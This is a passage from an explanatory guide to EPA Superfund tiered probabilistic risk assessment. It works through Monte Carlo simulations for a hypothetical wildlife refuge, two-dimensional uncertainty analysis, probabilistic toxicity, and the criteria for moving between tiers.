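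At a meeting on these results, people questioned whether some of the default inputs, such as 25 years of exposure, suited this site, but they didn't know which inputs to investigate. The Tier 1 sensitivity analysis also couldn't show where the point estimate fell in the risk distribution. EPA therefore moved its assessment of risk to the fishery biologists to Tier 2.

### Two simulations and a survey

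For the preliminary run, EPA kept the concentration at 8,444 mg/kg and replaced these inputs with distributions:

| Input | RME value in Tier 1 | Preliminary distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Soil swallowed (mg/day) | 100 | Triangular: 0, 50, 100 |
| Soil stuck to skin (mg/cm²) | 0.2 | Uniform: 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Days per year | 225 | Triangular: 200, 225, 250 |
| Years at the site | 25 | Lognormal: mean 11.7, standard deviation 7.0 |
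| Body weight (kg) | 70 | Lognormal: mean 71.75, standard deviation 14.2 |

The figures for years at the site come largely from national data on how long people stay in similar occupations. (Skin area also has a distribution, but its standard deviation is only 0.2% of its mean. Adults differ far more than that, so the figure is probably a mistake, though it has little effect on the result.)

Suppose the first simulated biologist swallows 60 mg of soil a day, has 0.15 mg of soil on each square centimetre of exposed skin, weighs 80 kg, and works 220 days a year for 8 years. This biologist's risk is 0.45 in 10,000. The second swallows 45 mg, has 0.12 mg per square centimetre, weighs 62 kg, and works 230 days a year for 22 years. Although the second biologist takes in less ChemX each day, the longer exposure and lower body weight raise the risk to 1.3 in 10,000.

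EPA repeated the draw 10,000 times with Latin hypercube sampling, which kept the 95th percentile stable to within 1%. The Tier 1 estimate of 2.4 in 10,000 was at the 99th percentile, so about 1% of the simulated biologists had a higher risk.

The run also showed which inputs accounted for the differences in risk between biologists. EPA calculated the rank correlation between each input and risk, which would be 1 if both put the biologists in the same order. The correlation was 0.86 for years at the site, 0.30 for soil swallowed and −0.28 for body weight. Squaring 0.86 suggests that years at the site explained roughly three-quarters of the variation.

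A survey therefore collected the length of service of 20 fishery biologists. EPA labels the data site-specific, but the refuge does not exist yet, so the biologists must have worked elsewhere. Their service ranged from 3.0 to 44.2 years, with a mean of 14.0 and a standard deviation of 9.4. Only one had stayed longer than the default of 25 years. But the mean and the spread were both larger than in the preliminary distribution, so the survey data did not lower the simulated risk.

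EPA fitted a lognormal distribution to the survey, cut it off at 44 years and ran the simulation again. It also recalculated the point estimate. The new figure implies a stay of about 32 years, which is the 95th percentile of the fitted curve before the cut-off. All the risks in this table are per 10,000, so the level of concern is 1:

| | Preliminary run | Refined run |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.57 | 0.67 |
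| 90th percentile | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 95th percentile | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 99th percentile | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| RME point estimate | 2.4 | 3.1 |

EPA used the 95th percentile, its recommended starting point, as the RME risk. This risk was 2.1 in 10,000, above the level of concern. EPA decided that more data on soil ingestion were not worth collecting. The project manager and the other participants chose to remove the surface soil from the 5-acre spill area and cover the refuge area with clean fill before construction.

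### Did the extra work matter?

The Tier 1 estimate inside the spill area was already above the level of concern, and after two simulations and a survey the area still needed cleanup. The extra work was not necessarily wasted, because nobody knew in advance how long the biologists would stay. If their average stay had been below about 6.7 years, with the same relative spread, the 95th percentile of risk would have fallen below 1 in 10,000. The simulation also showed that the Tier 1 estimate, although above the 95th percentile, was within the RME range (the 90th to 99.9th percentiles).

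However, the argument for the survey was weaker than it looks in the example. EPA summarised the RME range from the preliminary run as 1 to 4 in 10,000 and continued because the range was so close to the level of concern. But the lower end in EPA's table is 1.3 in 10,000, so the whole range was already above that level. A risk manager who trusted the distribution could have ordered the cleanup before the survey.

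The distribution may not have deserved that trust, because it depends on two assumptions that EPA did not test. EPA capped soil ingestion at 100 mg a day, the high-end value in Tier 1. If some biologists swallow more, the upper percentiles are too low. EPA also assumed that all the soil a biologist swallows comes from the spill area, although its central estimate in Tier 1 was half. Using half would lower the 95th percentile by roughly a quarter.

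The soil concentration matters far more. In both simulations, EPA fixed it at 8,444 mg/kg, which is 3.6 times the sample mean of 2,372 mg/kg. Risk is proportional to concentration, so using the sample mean would divide every result by 3.6. The Tier 1 estimate would drop from 2.4 to about 0.68 in 10,000, and the spill area would pass.

EPA's example does not include that calculation, or the ones in the next table, which scales the refined run to three concentrations. The middle one, 4,804 mg/kg, is the upper confidence limit that the bell-curve formula gives for the same 15 samples. Risks are again per 10,000:

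| Percentile of risk | At the sample mean (2,372 mg/kg) | At the bell-curve limit (4,804 mg/kg) | At the limit EPA used (8,444 mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 90th | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| 95th | 0.59 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 99th | 0.90 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 99.9th | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The 95th percentile reaches the level of concern at an average concentration of about 4,000 mg/kg. The case for a cleanup depends on whether the true average across the 5 acres is above that figure, and 15 samples are too few to tell.

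Most of the difficulty comes from one sample, which contains 21,296 mg/kg, or 60% of the total for all 15 samples. The other 14 average 1,020 mg/kg, less than the average outside the spill area, so the evidence that the spill area is more contaminated than the rest of the site depends on this one measurement. Without it, Land's method would give an upper limit of roughly 3,100 mg/kg, and the Tier 1 estimate would be about 0.9 in 10,000. However, an assessor has no good reason to discard the sample, since spills tend to leave small patches of very contaminated soil.

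The sample mean is still not the right value to use. EPA's *Supplemental Guidance to RAGS* (1992), a bulletin on the concentration term, justifies the upper limit as giving reasonable confidence that the assessor will not underestimate the true site average. If the contaminated patch covered one-fifteenth of the spill area, 15 randomly placed samples would miss it completely about 36% of the time. The assessor would then calculate a mean near 1,000 mg/kg, with no sign of the error. Using the mean would also remove a reason to sample thoroughly, because a responsible party could take a few samples and hope to miss the worst soil.

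The sample mean can also be too high, because investigators tend to sample where they expect the most contamination. If they did so here, the average concentration a biologist encounters could be well below 2,372 mg/kg. When different methods give very different upper limits, EPA advises assessors to explain the difference and check whether it could affect the decision. Both limits in the table put the 95th percentile above the level of concern, but the lower one does so by only 20%.

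The simulation could not have revealed this problem because concentration was a fixed input. It doesn't vary from one simulated biologist to the next, so it has no correlation with risk and does not appear in EPA's ranking of influential inputs. The participants paid for information about the top-ranked input, which changed the 95th percentile by about 30%. Using the upper limit instead of the sample mean for concentration changes it by a factor of 3.6. EPA could have shown this with almost no extra work by using its own method for uncertain quantities and repeating the run with a low, a middle and a high concentration.

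The survey money would probably have been better spent on more soil samples. EPA notes that the concentration is often the main source of uncertainty in a Superfund assessment, and that at the vast majority of sites it is also the easiest input to get data on. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, about 30 samples instead of 15 would lower the bell-curve limit to 4,000 mg/kg, although that formula tends to give limits that are too low for such skewed data. Samples around the highest reading could also have shown how far the contaminated patch extends. If it were small, a crew might have dug it out and left most of the 5 acres alone, doing less damage to the habitat.

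## Tier 3: separating uncertainty from variability

The wildlife refuge simulation modeled differences between biologists in detail but fixed the average soil concentration, the largest uncertainty, at a single high value. The main Tier 3 tool, two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, gives uncertain quantities their own distributions and samples them in a separate loop, so uncertainty and variability do not mix.

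### How the two loops work

1. Sort the inputs. The number of years that people stay at a site varies from person to person. The mean of those years is a single number, but it is uncertain if a survey covered only 20 people.
2. In the outer loop, draw one value for each uncertain quantity and treat it as true for the moment.
3. In the inner loop, simulate the whole population with those values, as in Tier 2, and record the percentiles of risk.
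4. Go back to step 2, draw new values and simulate the population again.
5. Collect the results for each percentile. After 1,000 passes through the outer loop, the assessor has 1,000 estimates of the 95th percentile. Sorted from low to high, the 50th and the 950th mark the ends of a 90% range.

In the earlier example of workers with identical habits and two equally likely soil concentrations, about half the outer passes would put every worker's risk above 1 in 10,000, and the rest would put no one's above it. The risk manager would learn there is a 50% chance that the whole workforce is above that level.

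An assessor can report the result in two ways. In an example from EPA, the best estimate is that 10% of people have a risk above 1 in 1,000,000. The assessor can hold that risk level fixed and say she is 95% sure that no more than 20% of people exceed it. Or she can hold the percentile fixed and say she is 95% sure that the 90th percentile of risk is no higher than 2 in 1,000,000. EPA suggests calling such a range a "credible interval", because it usually depends on judgement as well as statistics.

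Each outer draw has to produce a plausible combination of parameter values. If the mean and standard deviation of a soil concentration are both uncertain, drawing them independently will sometimes pair a high mean with a very small standard deviation. EPA doubts that such a pairing is realistic and suggests keeping the standard deviation in proportion to the mean.

### One example, two methods

EPA also ran a two-dimensional simulation of the previous section's hypothetical soil, treating the amount of soil swallowed and the longest stay as uncertain. The other inputs were the same as in the three one-dimensional runs. Days of exposure per year varied from person to person between 200 and 350, and years at the site followed a lognormal distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 10, cut off at the longest stay.

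| | Three one-dimensional runs | One two-dimensional run |
|---|---|---|
| Soil swallowed (mg/day) | 50, 100 or 200 | Any value from 50 to 200, all equally likely |
| Longest stay (years) | 26, 33 or 40 | Any value from 26 to 40, all equally likely |
| Calculations of risk | 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 | 250 × 2,000 = 500,000 |
| 95th percentile of risk, per 1,000,000 | About 7 to 35 | 9.1 to 31 (90% range), with a median of 19 |

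The two-dimensional run took about 17 times as many calculations, which matters little on a modern computer. Its range is narrower mainly because it leaves out the most extreme 5% of results at each end. The lowest and highest of its 250 estimates were 7.7 and 34 in 1,000,000, almost the same as the limits from the three one-dimensional runs. EPA concluded that the two methods can give the same results and prefers repeated one-dimensional runs when only a few quantities are uncertain, because they are easier to carry out and explain.

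The second method, a two-dimensional run, also estimates how likely different values of the 95th percentile are. The three runs show only that it could be as low as 7 or as high as 35 in 1,000,000. From the two-dimensional run, an assessor can report a 5% chance that it is above 31 in 1,000,000 and a 50% chance that it is above 19 in 1,000,000.

Whether that is useful depends on the level of concern. If the level were 1 in 10,000 (100 in 1,000,000), a single run with both uncertain values at their highest would be enough to show that the risk is below it, since that run gives only 35 in 1,000,000. If the level were 20 in 1,000,000, two of the three runs would fall below it and one above, and the two-dimensional run would give about a one-half chance of exceeding it.

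That probability depends partly on how EPA represented the evidence on soil ingestion. Three studies gave equally plausible values, which EPA turned into a uniform distribution from 50 to 200 mg a day. Two-thirds of that distribution lies above 100 mg, the middle study's value. If the same three values are instead each given a one-in-three chance of being right, only the 200 mg value puts the 95th percentile of risk above 20 in 1,000,000, regardless of the maximum length of stay assumed. The probability then falls from about one half to one third.

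The number of outer passes also limits precision. With 250 passes, only about a dozen results lie beyond each end of the 90% range, and EPA notes that more passes may be necessary in practice.

### What a second loop would have shown at the refuge

A two-dimensional analysis of the wildlife refuge would put the average soil concentration in the outer loop. The distribution for that average would replace its 95% upper confidence limit, since using both would count the same uncertainty twice. EPA did not run this analysis, but its published figures allow a rough version.

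The 95th percentile of risk reaches the level of concern, 1 in 10,000, when the average concentration is about 4,000 mg/kg. The 15 samples have a mean of 2,372 mg/kg and a standard deviation of 5,348 mg/kg. One method EPA lists describes uncertainty about the average with Student's t distribution, which is also the basis for the bell-curve limit in the previous section. By this method, there is about a 13% chance that the true average exceeds 4,000 mg/kg, and therefore that the 95th percentile of risk exceeds the level of concern.

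However, Student's t fits these samples poorly. It also gives a 5% chance that the average concentration is below zero, which is impossible. Another method on EPA's list repeatedly draws 15 values at random from the 15 measurements, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean each time. That method gives about 10%. Land's method, which puts the 95% limit at 8,444 mg/kg, would probably give a higher figure than either.

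With any of these methods, the risk manager has to decide how confident to be that the risk is acceptable. In Tier 2, using the 95% upper confidence limit on the average concentration set that level automatically. Because risk is proportional to concentration, this amounted to requiring 95% confidence that the risk was below the level of concern. A 13% chance of exceeding that level fails the test, but a risk manager worried about damage to the habitat might accept it. At this tier, EPA asks whether the uncertainty is acceptable but does not say how much is too much.

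Two loops also let analysts rank inputs separately by how much they make risk differ between people (the inner loop) and how much they make the 95th percentile uncertain (the outer loop). In an EPA example, the mean soil concentration contributed most to that uncertainty. Going from 25 to 50 samples brought the whole 90% range for the 95th percentile below 1 in 100,000, provided the new samples had the same mean and standard deviation. At the refuge, an outer-loop ranking would have given the participants a reason to pay for soil sampling before surveying lengths of service.

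### Adding up short exposures

EPA places three other methods in Tier 3. One of them, microexposure event analysis, divides the exposure period into short steps, such as months, calculates the dose in each and adds up the doses. At each step, the computer draws new values for the inputs that change over time, whereas the standard equation uses a single value of each input for the whole period.

Suppose a plume of solvent is moving past a well, and the concentration in the well water drops by 20% every three months. (EPA gives an example with drops of 16 to 25%.) If the decline continued at that rate, someone who drank the water for 30 years would take in as much solvent as they would in 15 months at the starting concentration. An assessor who used the starting concentration for all 30 years would overestimate the dose 24-fold.

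The length of the time step can bias the result. If the computer draws a child's soil intake independently each month, high and low months tend to cancel out, and the spread of yearly averages between children shrinks to about 29% of the spread from a single yearly draw. But a child who swallows a lot of soil in May probably does so in June as well, so independent draws would make the high end of the distribution too low. To remedy this, the model can keep each simulated child in the same quartile of the distribution throughout, or start from the previous month's value and change it a little.

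### Using the location of each sample

Soil samples taken a metre apart often contain similar amounts of a contaminant, so the second adds little information. Ordinary formulas for an average treat the samples as independent. Geostatistics uses the location of each sample to estimate how similar nearby concentrations are.

EPA uses 625 samples on a square grid to show how correlation between neighbouring samples reduces the effective sample size. If neighbouring samples are uncorrelated, they count as 625 independent observations. At a correlation of 0.539 they count as only 64, and at 0.957 as only 3.

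Location also affects how much weight each sample deserves. In one simple method, the assessor gives every point on the site the concentration of the nearest sample, then averages over the area. The highest sample at the refuge has one-fifteenth the weight in the ordinary mean. If the area closest to that sample were 2% of the spill area, and the rest averaged 1,020 mg/kg, the area-weighted average would be about 1,430 mg/kg instead of 2,372. A more elaborate method, kriging, estimates the concentration at an unsampled point from the samples around it, based on how the similarity between concentrations declines with distance.

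Geostatistics can also use samples from outside the area where people are exposed, which an ordinary average leaves out. But EPA cautions that geostatistics can fill gaps only to a limited extent where data are sparse, and that sampling a site well is still the best way to understand the risk.

### Updating a simulation with new data

Bayesian Monte Carlo analysis combines an existing simulation with new measurements. The simulation supplies a set of possible outcomes, all equally likely at first. When new data arrive, the assessor works out how probable those data would be if each outcome were true, and reweights the outcomes accordingly:

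new probability of an outcome = (old probability × probability of the data if the outcome is true) ÷ sum of the same product over all outcomes

EPA illustrates this with a dioxin in soil. A model predicts how much dioxin people near the site should have in their blood, and researchers then test some of them. If the test results are four times as probable under one simulated outcome as under another, the first outcome gets four times the weight of the second. The assessor can use the blood data without repeating the original analysis. (The same calculation can estimate what new data would be worth before anyone pays for them.)

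The old probabilities can come partly from expert judgement, which is useful when nobody can measure a quantity directly. But it introduces bias, because people tend to underestimate how uncertain they are. An overconfident starting distribution gives almost no weight to some outcomes, and a few new measurements may not be enough to correct it.

### Why a Tier 3 method can come early

At the refuge, mapping the contamination right after Tier 1 would probably have been more useful than either Tier 2 simulation. EPA uses a similar example to explain why it allows flexibility. After the point estimate, an assessor may find that geostatistics would better estimate the average concentration or help plan further sampling. The assessor can then use the improved upper confidence limit in a Tier 2 simulation, or the full distribution for the average in a two-dimensional one. All the Tier 3 methods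 except two-dimensional Monte Carlo also work with a point estimate. Even a first two-dimensional run may need no new data if it only describes the uncertainty in the existing data.

EPA considers it "far more important that a deliberative process take place and be documented" than that each tool be used only in its assigned tier. The tiers therefore serve mainly to limit unnecessary complexity.

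### Why human toxicity stays fixed

Even at Tier 3, human health assessments represent toxicity with a single slope factor or reference dose. In ecological assessments, however, EPA allows distributions for toxicity, including distributions that show how sensitivity to a chemical varies between species.

The exclusion dates from EPA's 1997 policy, which postponed probabilistic analysis of human dose-response (the relation between dose and harm) until the agency had studied it further. In 2001, EPA still wanted national agreement on each chemical first, and it asked anyone interested to contact Superfund headquarters about contributing to a national process.

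This reasoning is partly persuasive. A chemical's potency does not depend on the site, and collecting more soil samples or surveying local residents would normally reveal nothing about it. If each site could develop its own toxicity distribution, two towns with the same contamination could get different cleanups because their consultants interpreted the same animal studies differently. Responsible parties would also have a strong incentive to argue for a lower potency, and regional staff would have to repeat a difficult scientific dispute at each site.

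Even with national agreement, if a distribution replaced the slope factor, someone would have to decide which percentile of toxicity to compare with 1 in 10,000. EPA defines the slope factor as a plausible upper-bound estimate, and the Superfund regulation states its risk range in terms of upper-bound risk. Using the median would probably lower most risk estimates and weaken cleanups without any formal change in the standard.

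The main objection is that toxicity may be much more uncertain than exposure. *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 National Academies report on how EPA assesses risk, described dose-response as being as complex as exposure, with similar problems of uncertainty and variability. A later review, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose-Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, found that in its example datasets, the 90% range for the dose that would cause an effect of a given size in 1% of people spanned a factor of 40 to 60.

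EPA's soil example gives a sense of scale. Its 90% range for the 95th percentile of risk, from 9.1 to 31 in 1,000,000, spans a factor of 3.4. Suppose toxicity added an independent uncertainty spanning a factor of 50, and both uncertainties followed a bell curve on a log scale. The combined range would then span a factor of about 60. If the assessor eliminated all the uncertainty about soil ingestion and length of stay, the range would shrink only from 60-fold to 50-fold. (The review's examples are not slope factors for carcinogens, so the true figure for this chemical could be quite different.)

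A Tier 3 result is therefore conditional on the toxicity value. In the soil example, if the slope factor is correct, there is a 5% chance that the 95th percentile of risk exceeds 31 in 1,000,000. Because the slope factor is an upper-bound estimate, the actual risk may well be below the bottom of the range.

The objection is weaker for decisions that compare sites, or groups of workers at a site, exposed to the same chemical. An error in the slope factor multiplies every risk estimate for that chemical by the same amount, so it doesn't change which site or group has the higher risk. It does affect whether a site's estimated risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 and how the risks from different chemicals compare.

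### Probabilistic toxicity since 2001

EPA argues against developing toxicity distributions site by site. Its argument would not apply to a distribution that national experts agreed on for use at every site. Much of the later work has been about how to produce such a distribution.

The traditional method for harms other than cancer resembles a Tier 1 point estimate. The assessor takes a dose from a study, usually of animals, and divides it by fixed factors for differences between animals and people, differences among people and other gaps in the data. Two factors of 10, for example, give a reference dose 100 times lower than the study dose. This is another case of stacked caution. The reference dose is meant to be a dose without appreciable risk, so it does not show how many people would be harmed at twice or ten times that dose. Chiu (2020) made this criticism in a set of slides, arguing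 that most chemical "risk assessments" are actually "safety assessments".

According to Chiu, a 1994 National Academies report recommended presenting uncertainty in numbers. The Academies' *Science and Decisions* recommended probabilistic methods and a unified approach to cancer and other harms, and their 2014 review of EPA's toxicity programme recommended systematic uncertainty analysis and wider use of Bayesian methods.

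The World Health Organization's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) gives a step-by-step method that replaces the reference dose with a target human dose. This is the dose at which a chosen share of the population has an effect of a chosen size or larger. For instance, an assessor might ask what dose would cut the red blood cell count by at least 10% in 1% of people. Both percentages are policy choices that readers can see in the result.

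The assessor then describes the uncertainty in the study dose, in each adjustment from the study to the human population, and in how much people differ in sensitivity. WHO offers three ways to combine these uncertainties:

- Multiply all the lower bounds together and all the upper bounds together. This is quick but exaggerates the range, for the same reason that stacking high-end inputs exaggerates a point estimate.
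- Use an approximate probabilistic calculation, for which WHO supplies a spreadsheet called APROBA.
- Run a full probabilistic analysis.

The result is a range of doses and an indication of which uncertainty contributes most. WHO also supplies preliminary default distributions based on historical data, so an assessor can apply the method to a chemical with only an ordinary animal study. In such cases the result depends heavily on the defaults, much as Tier 1 results depend on EPA's default exposure values. The second edition corrected a calculation error in the first. Some of the contributors later extended the spreadsheet to combine the toxicity results with a distribution of exposure, as WHO notes on its page for the guidance. In principle, combining the two is the step missing from Superfund's Tier 3.

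EPA has used probabilistic methods for human dose-response outside Superfund. EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) includes a study in which experts judged how deaths rise with exposure to fine particles in the air. This use is consistent with the reason EPA gave in 2001, because fine particles are a national problem with a national regulator.

Superfund guidance still discourages treating toxicity probabilistically at individual sites, and the elimination of EPA's research office in 2025 has made it harder to rely on a national process that does this for each chemical.

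### Wrong equations and missing routes

The outer loop handles uncertainty about input values but does not by itself handle uncertainty about the model or the scenario. WHO's exposure guidance (2008) uses the same three categories as EPA and covers both numerical and verbal ways to describe them.

EPA recommends addressing uncertainty about the model by running more than one and comparing the results. For example, an assessor may need to predict the concentration of tetrachloroethylene, a solvent, in groundwater ten years from now. Several models of how the chemical moves and breaks down may fit the site, and their predictions could differ by more than any one model's 90% range. The assessor could give each model a probability and choose among them in the outer loop, but those probabilities would be judgements, and models with the same error would give similar predictions.

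Measurements are a better check where they are possible. If a model predicts how much of a contaminant vegetables take up from the soil, assessors can test vegetables grown at the site. This tests the prediction, whereas more passes through either loop would only repeat it.

Scenario uncertainty is harder to deal with because the assessment may leave out something nobody thought of. If residents eat fish from a contaminated creek and the assessment covers only soil and drinking water, the calculated dose from fish is zero in every pass through both loops. The 90% range may be narrow and numerically stable but far too low. Residents are more likely than a statistician to notice that fish are missing from the assessment.

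As assessors include more sources of uncertainty, the range around each percentile usually gets wider. EPA warns that this can look like a loss of confidence to managers who expect more analysis to bring more certainty. The width of the range alone is a poor guide to the quality of the analysis. A two-dimensional analysis that includes uncertainty only in soil ingestion and length of stay will often give a narrower range than one that also includes uncertainty in soil concentration, because it treats the concentration as known.

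## What triggers a move to the next tier

More analysis does not always make a decision easier, so a risk manager needs a way to tell when to stop. EPA describes a cycle of discussion after every analysis and some conditions under which the manager can end it, but offers no formula.

### The decision loop

1. The risk assessor presents the results, and the risk manager decides whether they are sufficient. The manager considers agency policy, stakeholders' concerns, cost, schedule and feasibility as well as the risk estimate.
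2. If the results are sufficient, the manager leaves the tiers and completes the remedial investigation and feasibility study.
3. If they are not, the participants discuss the sensitivity analysis, identify missing data, consult stakeholders and consider whether a probabilistic analysis would help. They may also collect new data.
4. The manager chooses between refining the present tier and moving to a higher one, and the assessor revises the workplan.
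5. The assessor carries out the new analysis, and the loop starts again.

Talking to stakeholders can change a risk estimate more than a simulation would, because residents and employees often know how much time people spend at a site and what they eat. For example, railway workers may spend only 100 days a year at a site, so using the national default of 250 days would overestimate their risk by a factor of 2.5. An assessor who tests only fish fillets for metals could underestimate the risk if local people also eat the organs, where some metals accumulate.

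For new samples, EPA refers assessors to its data quality objectives process, in which planners state before sampling what decision the data must support and how much chance of error they will accept. The assessor then recalculates the point estimate with the new data, even if the site has reached a higher tier.

EPA's only general test for choosing between refinement and escalation is whether the benefit would justify the effort. In practice, the choice depends on what the manager needs to know. If the main uncertainty is the average concentration, more samples and a new point estimate may be enough. But a better point estimate won't help if the manager wants to know what share of people face a risk above the level of concern. The closest equivalent to a written trigger is the workplan for a probabilistic analysis, which should explain what value the extra work could add.

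### Distance and confidence after Tier 1

After a point estimate, the manager considers how far the estimate is from the level of concern and how much confidence to place in it. EPA gives direct advice for only two of the four combinations of distance and confidence. The other two entries in this table are inferences from EPA's general reasoning.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
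| Estimate clearly above or below the level of concern | Stop: plan a cleanup if the estimate is above the level, or take no further action if it is below | No direct advice. Check whether the doubt is large enough to reverse the answer, and refine Tier 1 if it is |
| Estimate close to the level of concern | No direct advice. Decide, or run a simple simulation to see where the estimate falls in the distribution | Stay in the process: look for better data and consider Tier 2 |

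The "level of concern" is ambiguous. EPA sometimes gives the whole Superfund risk range as an example, but the usual boundary for action is 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times below that boundary but in the middle of the range. If confidence is low, the manager could stop if the level of concern is the boundary, but would have to continue if it is the whole range.

At the hypothetical wildlife refuge, EPA used a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000. It called an estimate of 2.4 times the threshold "close" and moved to the next tier, but it accepted an estimate of 0.66 times the threshold as low enough to justify no action. The accepted estimate was closer to the threshold in relative terms, since a 1.5-fold increase would reach it. The two judgements are consistent only because Tier 1 estimates tend to be too high.

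The meaning of "confidence" also depends on the decision. A manager needs confidence that the risk estimate is not too low to take no action, and that it is not too high to order a cleanup. EPA blurs this difference in an example about a heavy metal in residential soil. It lists several facts that increase confidence in the risk estimates: the soil sampling was well designed, the body absorbs this form of the metal poorly, lawns cover the yards, and biological tests on residents are normal. It then concludes that the estimates are probably too high. If the calculation ignores lawns and poor absorption, they make it less likely that the true risk exceeds the estimate, but they don't make the estimate more accurate. They therefore support a decision not to act and weaken the case for a cleanup.

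### A test that uses numbers

For wildlife, EPA describes a more definite test of whether a simulation is likely to help. The assessor calculates two hazard quotients using the central tendency and reasonable maximum (RME) exposures and two doses from toxicity studies: the highest dose that caused no significant harm and the lowest dose that did.

highest quotient = RME ÷ highest dose without harm

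lowest quotient = central tendency exposure ÷ lowest dose with harm

A simulation may help when 1 lies between the lowest and highest hazard quotients. If even the highest quotient is clearly below 1, the risk is probably low and a simulation is unnecessary. If even the lowest is clearly above 1, the animals are at risk, and a simulation would add little unless the cleanup goal is hard to set.

The word "clearly" is still open to interpretation, but anyone can check on which side of 1 each quotient falls. A similar test also reproduces EPA's choices at the refuge. Outside the spill area, the central tendency and RME risks were 0.04 and 0.66 in 10,000, both below the level of concern, and EPA stopped. Inside, they were 0.15 and 2.4 in 10,000, on either side of the level, and EPA continued. (Both estimates use the same high value for soil concentration, so the test would miss a decision that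 depends on that value.)

EPA shows how the loop can continue in a hypothetical case of mammals near a lake polluted by a pesticide. The highest quotient was 27.4 and the lowest was 0.47. In a preliminary simulation, the 95th percentile of the quotient was 5.4 based on the dose without harm and 1.8 based on the dose with harm. EPA's regional advisory group on ecological risk concluded that the pesticide was very probably affecting some animals, but the quotients did not show how badly.

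The group therefore asked a contractor for a revised workplan. The toxicity study already contained enough data to relate dose to reproductive success, so the contractor refined the simulation without new fieldwork. In the refined simulation, about 81% of the animals would lose less than 10% of their reproductive success, while 6% would lose more than half. After consulting a field biologist, the group expected the population to decline over time and agreed that a cleanup was desirable.

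### Other reasons to escalate

A manager may want to know where the point estimate falls in the risk distribution. An estimate within the Superfund risk range may be at the 99th percentile, with lower percentiles in the RME range falling below the risk range. In EPA's view, this can strengthen a decision to take no further action if confidence in the result is high. An estimate at the 90th percentile would be less reassuring.

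A simulation can also help set a cleanup level, even at a site that obviously needs action. For the lake, the analyst chose a series of contamination cut-offs. For each one, the analyst removed the sediment above the cut-off from the calculation and simulated the animals again.

| Remove sediment above (parts per million) | Average loss of reproductive success | Loss at the 95th percentile | Share of lake needing cleanup |
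|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 8.9% | 59% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 48% | 3% |
| 80 | 7.0% | 45% | 5% |
| 60 | 5.9% | 36% | 8% |
| 40 | 4.4% | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 10% | 37% |

A cut-off of 20 parts per million would have protected nearly all the animals, but the risk manager chose 40 because that cleanup would disturb less than half as much of the lake. Hazard quotients would also have fallen as the cut-off was lowered, but they would not have shown how much harm remained at each level.

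For human health, the choice of method can directly change the cleanup level. In the refined refuge analysis, the soil goal for a risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 2,700 mg/kg using the point estimate and about 4,000 mg/kg using the 95th percentile of the simulation.

If the baseline assessment contained only point estimates, EPA says assessors should not introduce probabilistic methods later to develop the cleanup goal, because doing so would "undermine the tiered approach". The rule stops a responsible party from waiting until EPA has found an unacceptable risk and then using a simulation to argue for a weaker cleanup. But a site far above the level of concern can meet the Tier 1 test for action immediately, and if the manager leaves the tiered process at that point, a probabilistic cleanup goal is largely ruled out. The participants therefore need to consider the cleanup level before they agree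 that a point estimate is sufficient.

### When Tier 2 is not enough

After a one-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis, the manager compares the RME range (the 90th to 99.9th percentiles of risk) with the level of concern, checks where the point estimate falls, and considers how confident to be in the distribution. EPA gives three reasons for judging the analysis insufficient.

- The RME range is close to the Superfund risk range, and confidence in the distribution is low.
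- Uncertainty is high, and more than one input seems to be a major source of it.
- The point estimate differs significantly from the simulation, usually because it falls outside the RME range.

How close the risk is to the level of concern depends on whether the manager looks at the whole RME range or at one percentile within it. EPA allows either. Using the refuge's average soil measurement as the concentration, the 95th percentile of risk is 0.59 in 10,000, which is below the level of concern, but the 99.9th percentile is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above it. A manager could therefore stop if looking only at the 95th percentile, but not if the whole range must be below the level of concern.

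Several major uncertainties are the clearest reason to move to Tier 3. If a point estimate falls outside the RME range, the sensible response is normally to refine Tiers 1 and 2, because moving to Tier 3 would not correct a badly chosen input. EPA suggests reviewing the fixed values, the distributions and their limits. The cause may be a mistake or several high-end inputs that together push the estimate too far. In the earlier calculation, four equally variable inputs at their 95th percentiles put the estimate at the 99.95th percentile of risk, just outside the range.

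After Tier 3, the manager also asks whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. EPA illustrates this with four areas of a site, each with a 90% range around the 95th percentile of the hazard index, where 1 is the level of concern. In two areas the ranges are narrow, which gives high confidence that the risk is negligible in one and unacceptable in the other. In the other two areas, the 95th percentile probably exceeds 1, but the ranges are wide and further work might change the decision. There is no Tier 4, so if the results are still insufficient, the participants can collect more data or try another advanced method.

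### Stopping while uncertainty remains

A manager can end the tiered process while some uncertainty remains. In one of EPA's examples, the assessor is 95% confident that the RME risk is below the level of concern, and no further analysis is necessary.

The analysis may have to end when an important input is impractical to study further. For example, estimates of how much soil people swallow come from a few small studies, and a new one could be too expensive or too difficult to do well. In EPA's view, however, scarce data are not necessarily a reason to stop at Tier 1.

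The manager can then allow for the remaining uncertainty by choosing a percentile of risk other than the usual 95th. EPA suggests the 98th or 99th if uncertainty is substantial or the estimates may be too low, and a lower percentile, such as the 90th, if they are probably too high. This adjustment is often small. In the refined refuge simulation, moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile raises the risk by about 50%, whereas choosing between the sample mean and its upper confidence limit changes it by a factor of 3.6. The 99.9th percentile would be more protective, but EPA warns that estimates so far into the tail may be neither accurate nor plausible.

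A risk manager can also avoid moving to the next tier by choosing a stricter cleanup. EPA gives the example of a former nuclear site where a simulation produced a soil goal of 200 picocuries of plutonium per gram, based on the 95th percentile. Residents objected that the exposure assumptions did not fit their community, and their own assumptions led to a goal of 75 picocuries per gram. The risk manager compared the cost of a local survey and a new analysis with the cost of a stricter cleanup, judged the cleanup affordable, and proposed a goal based on the 99th percentile. The residents agreed, and work went ahead without further study because the decision no longer depended on settling how exposed they were.

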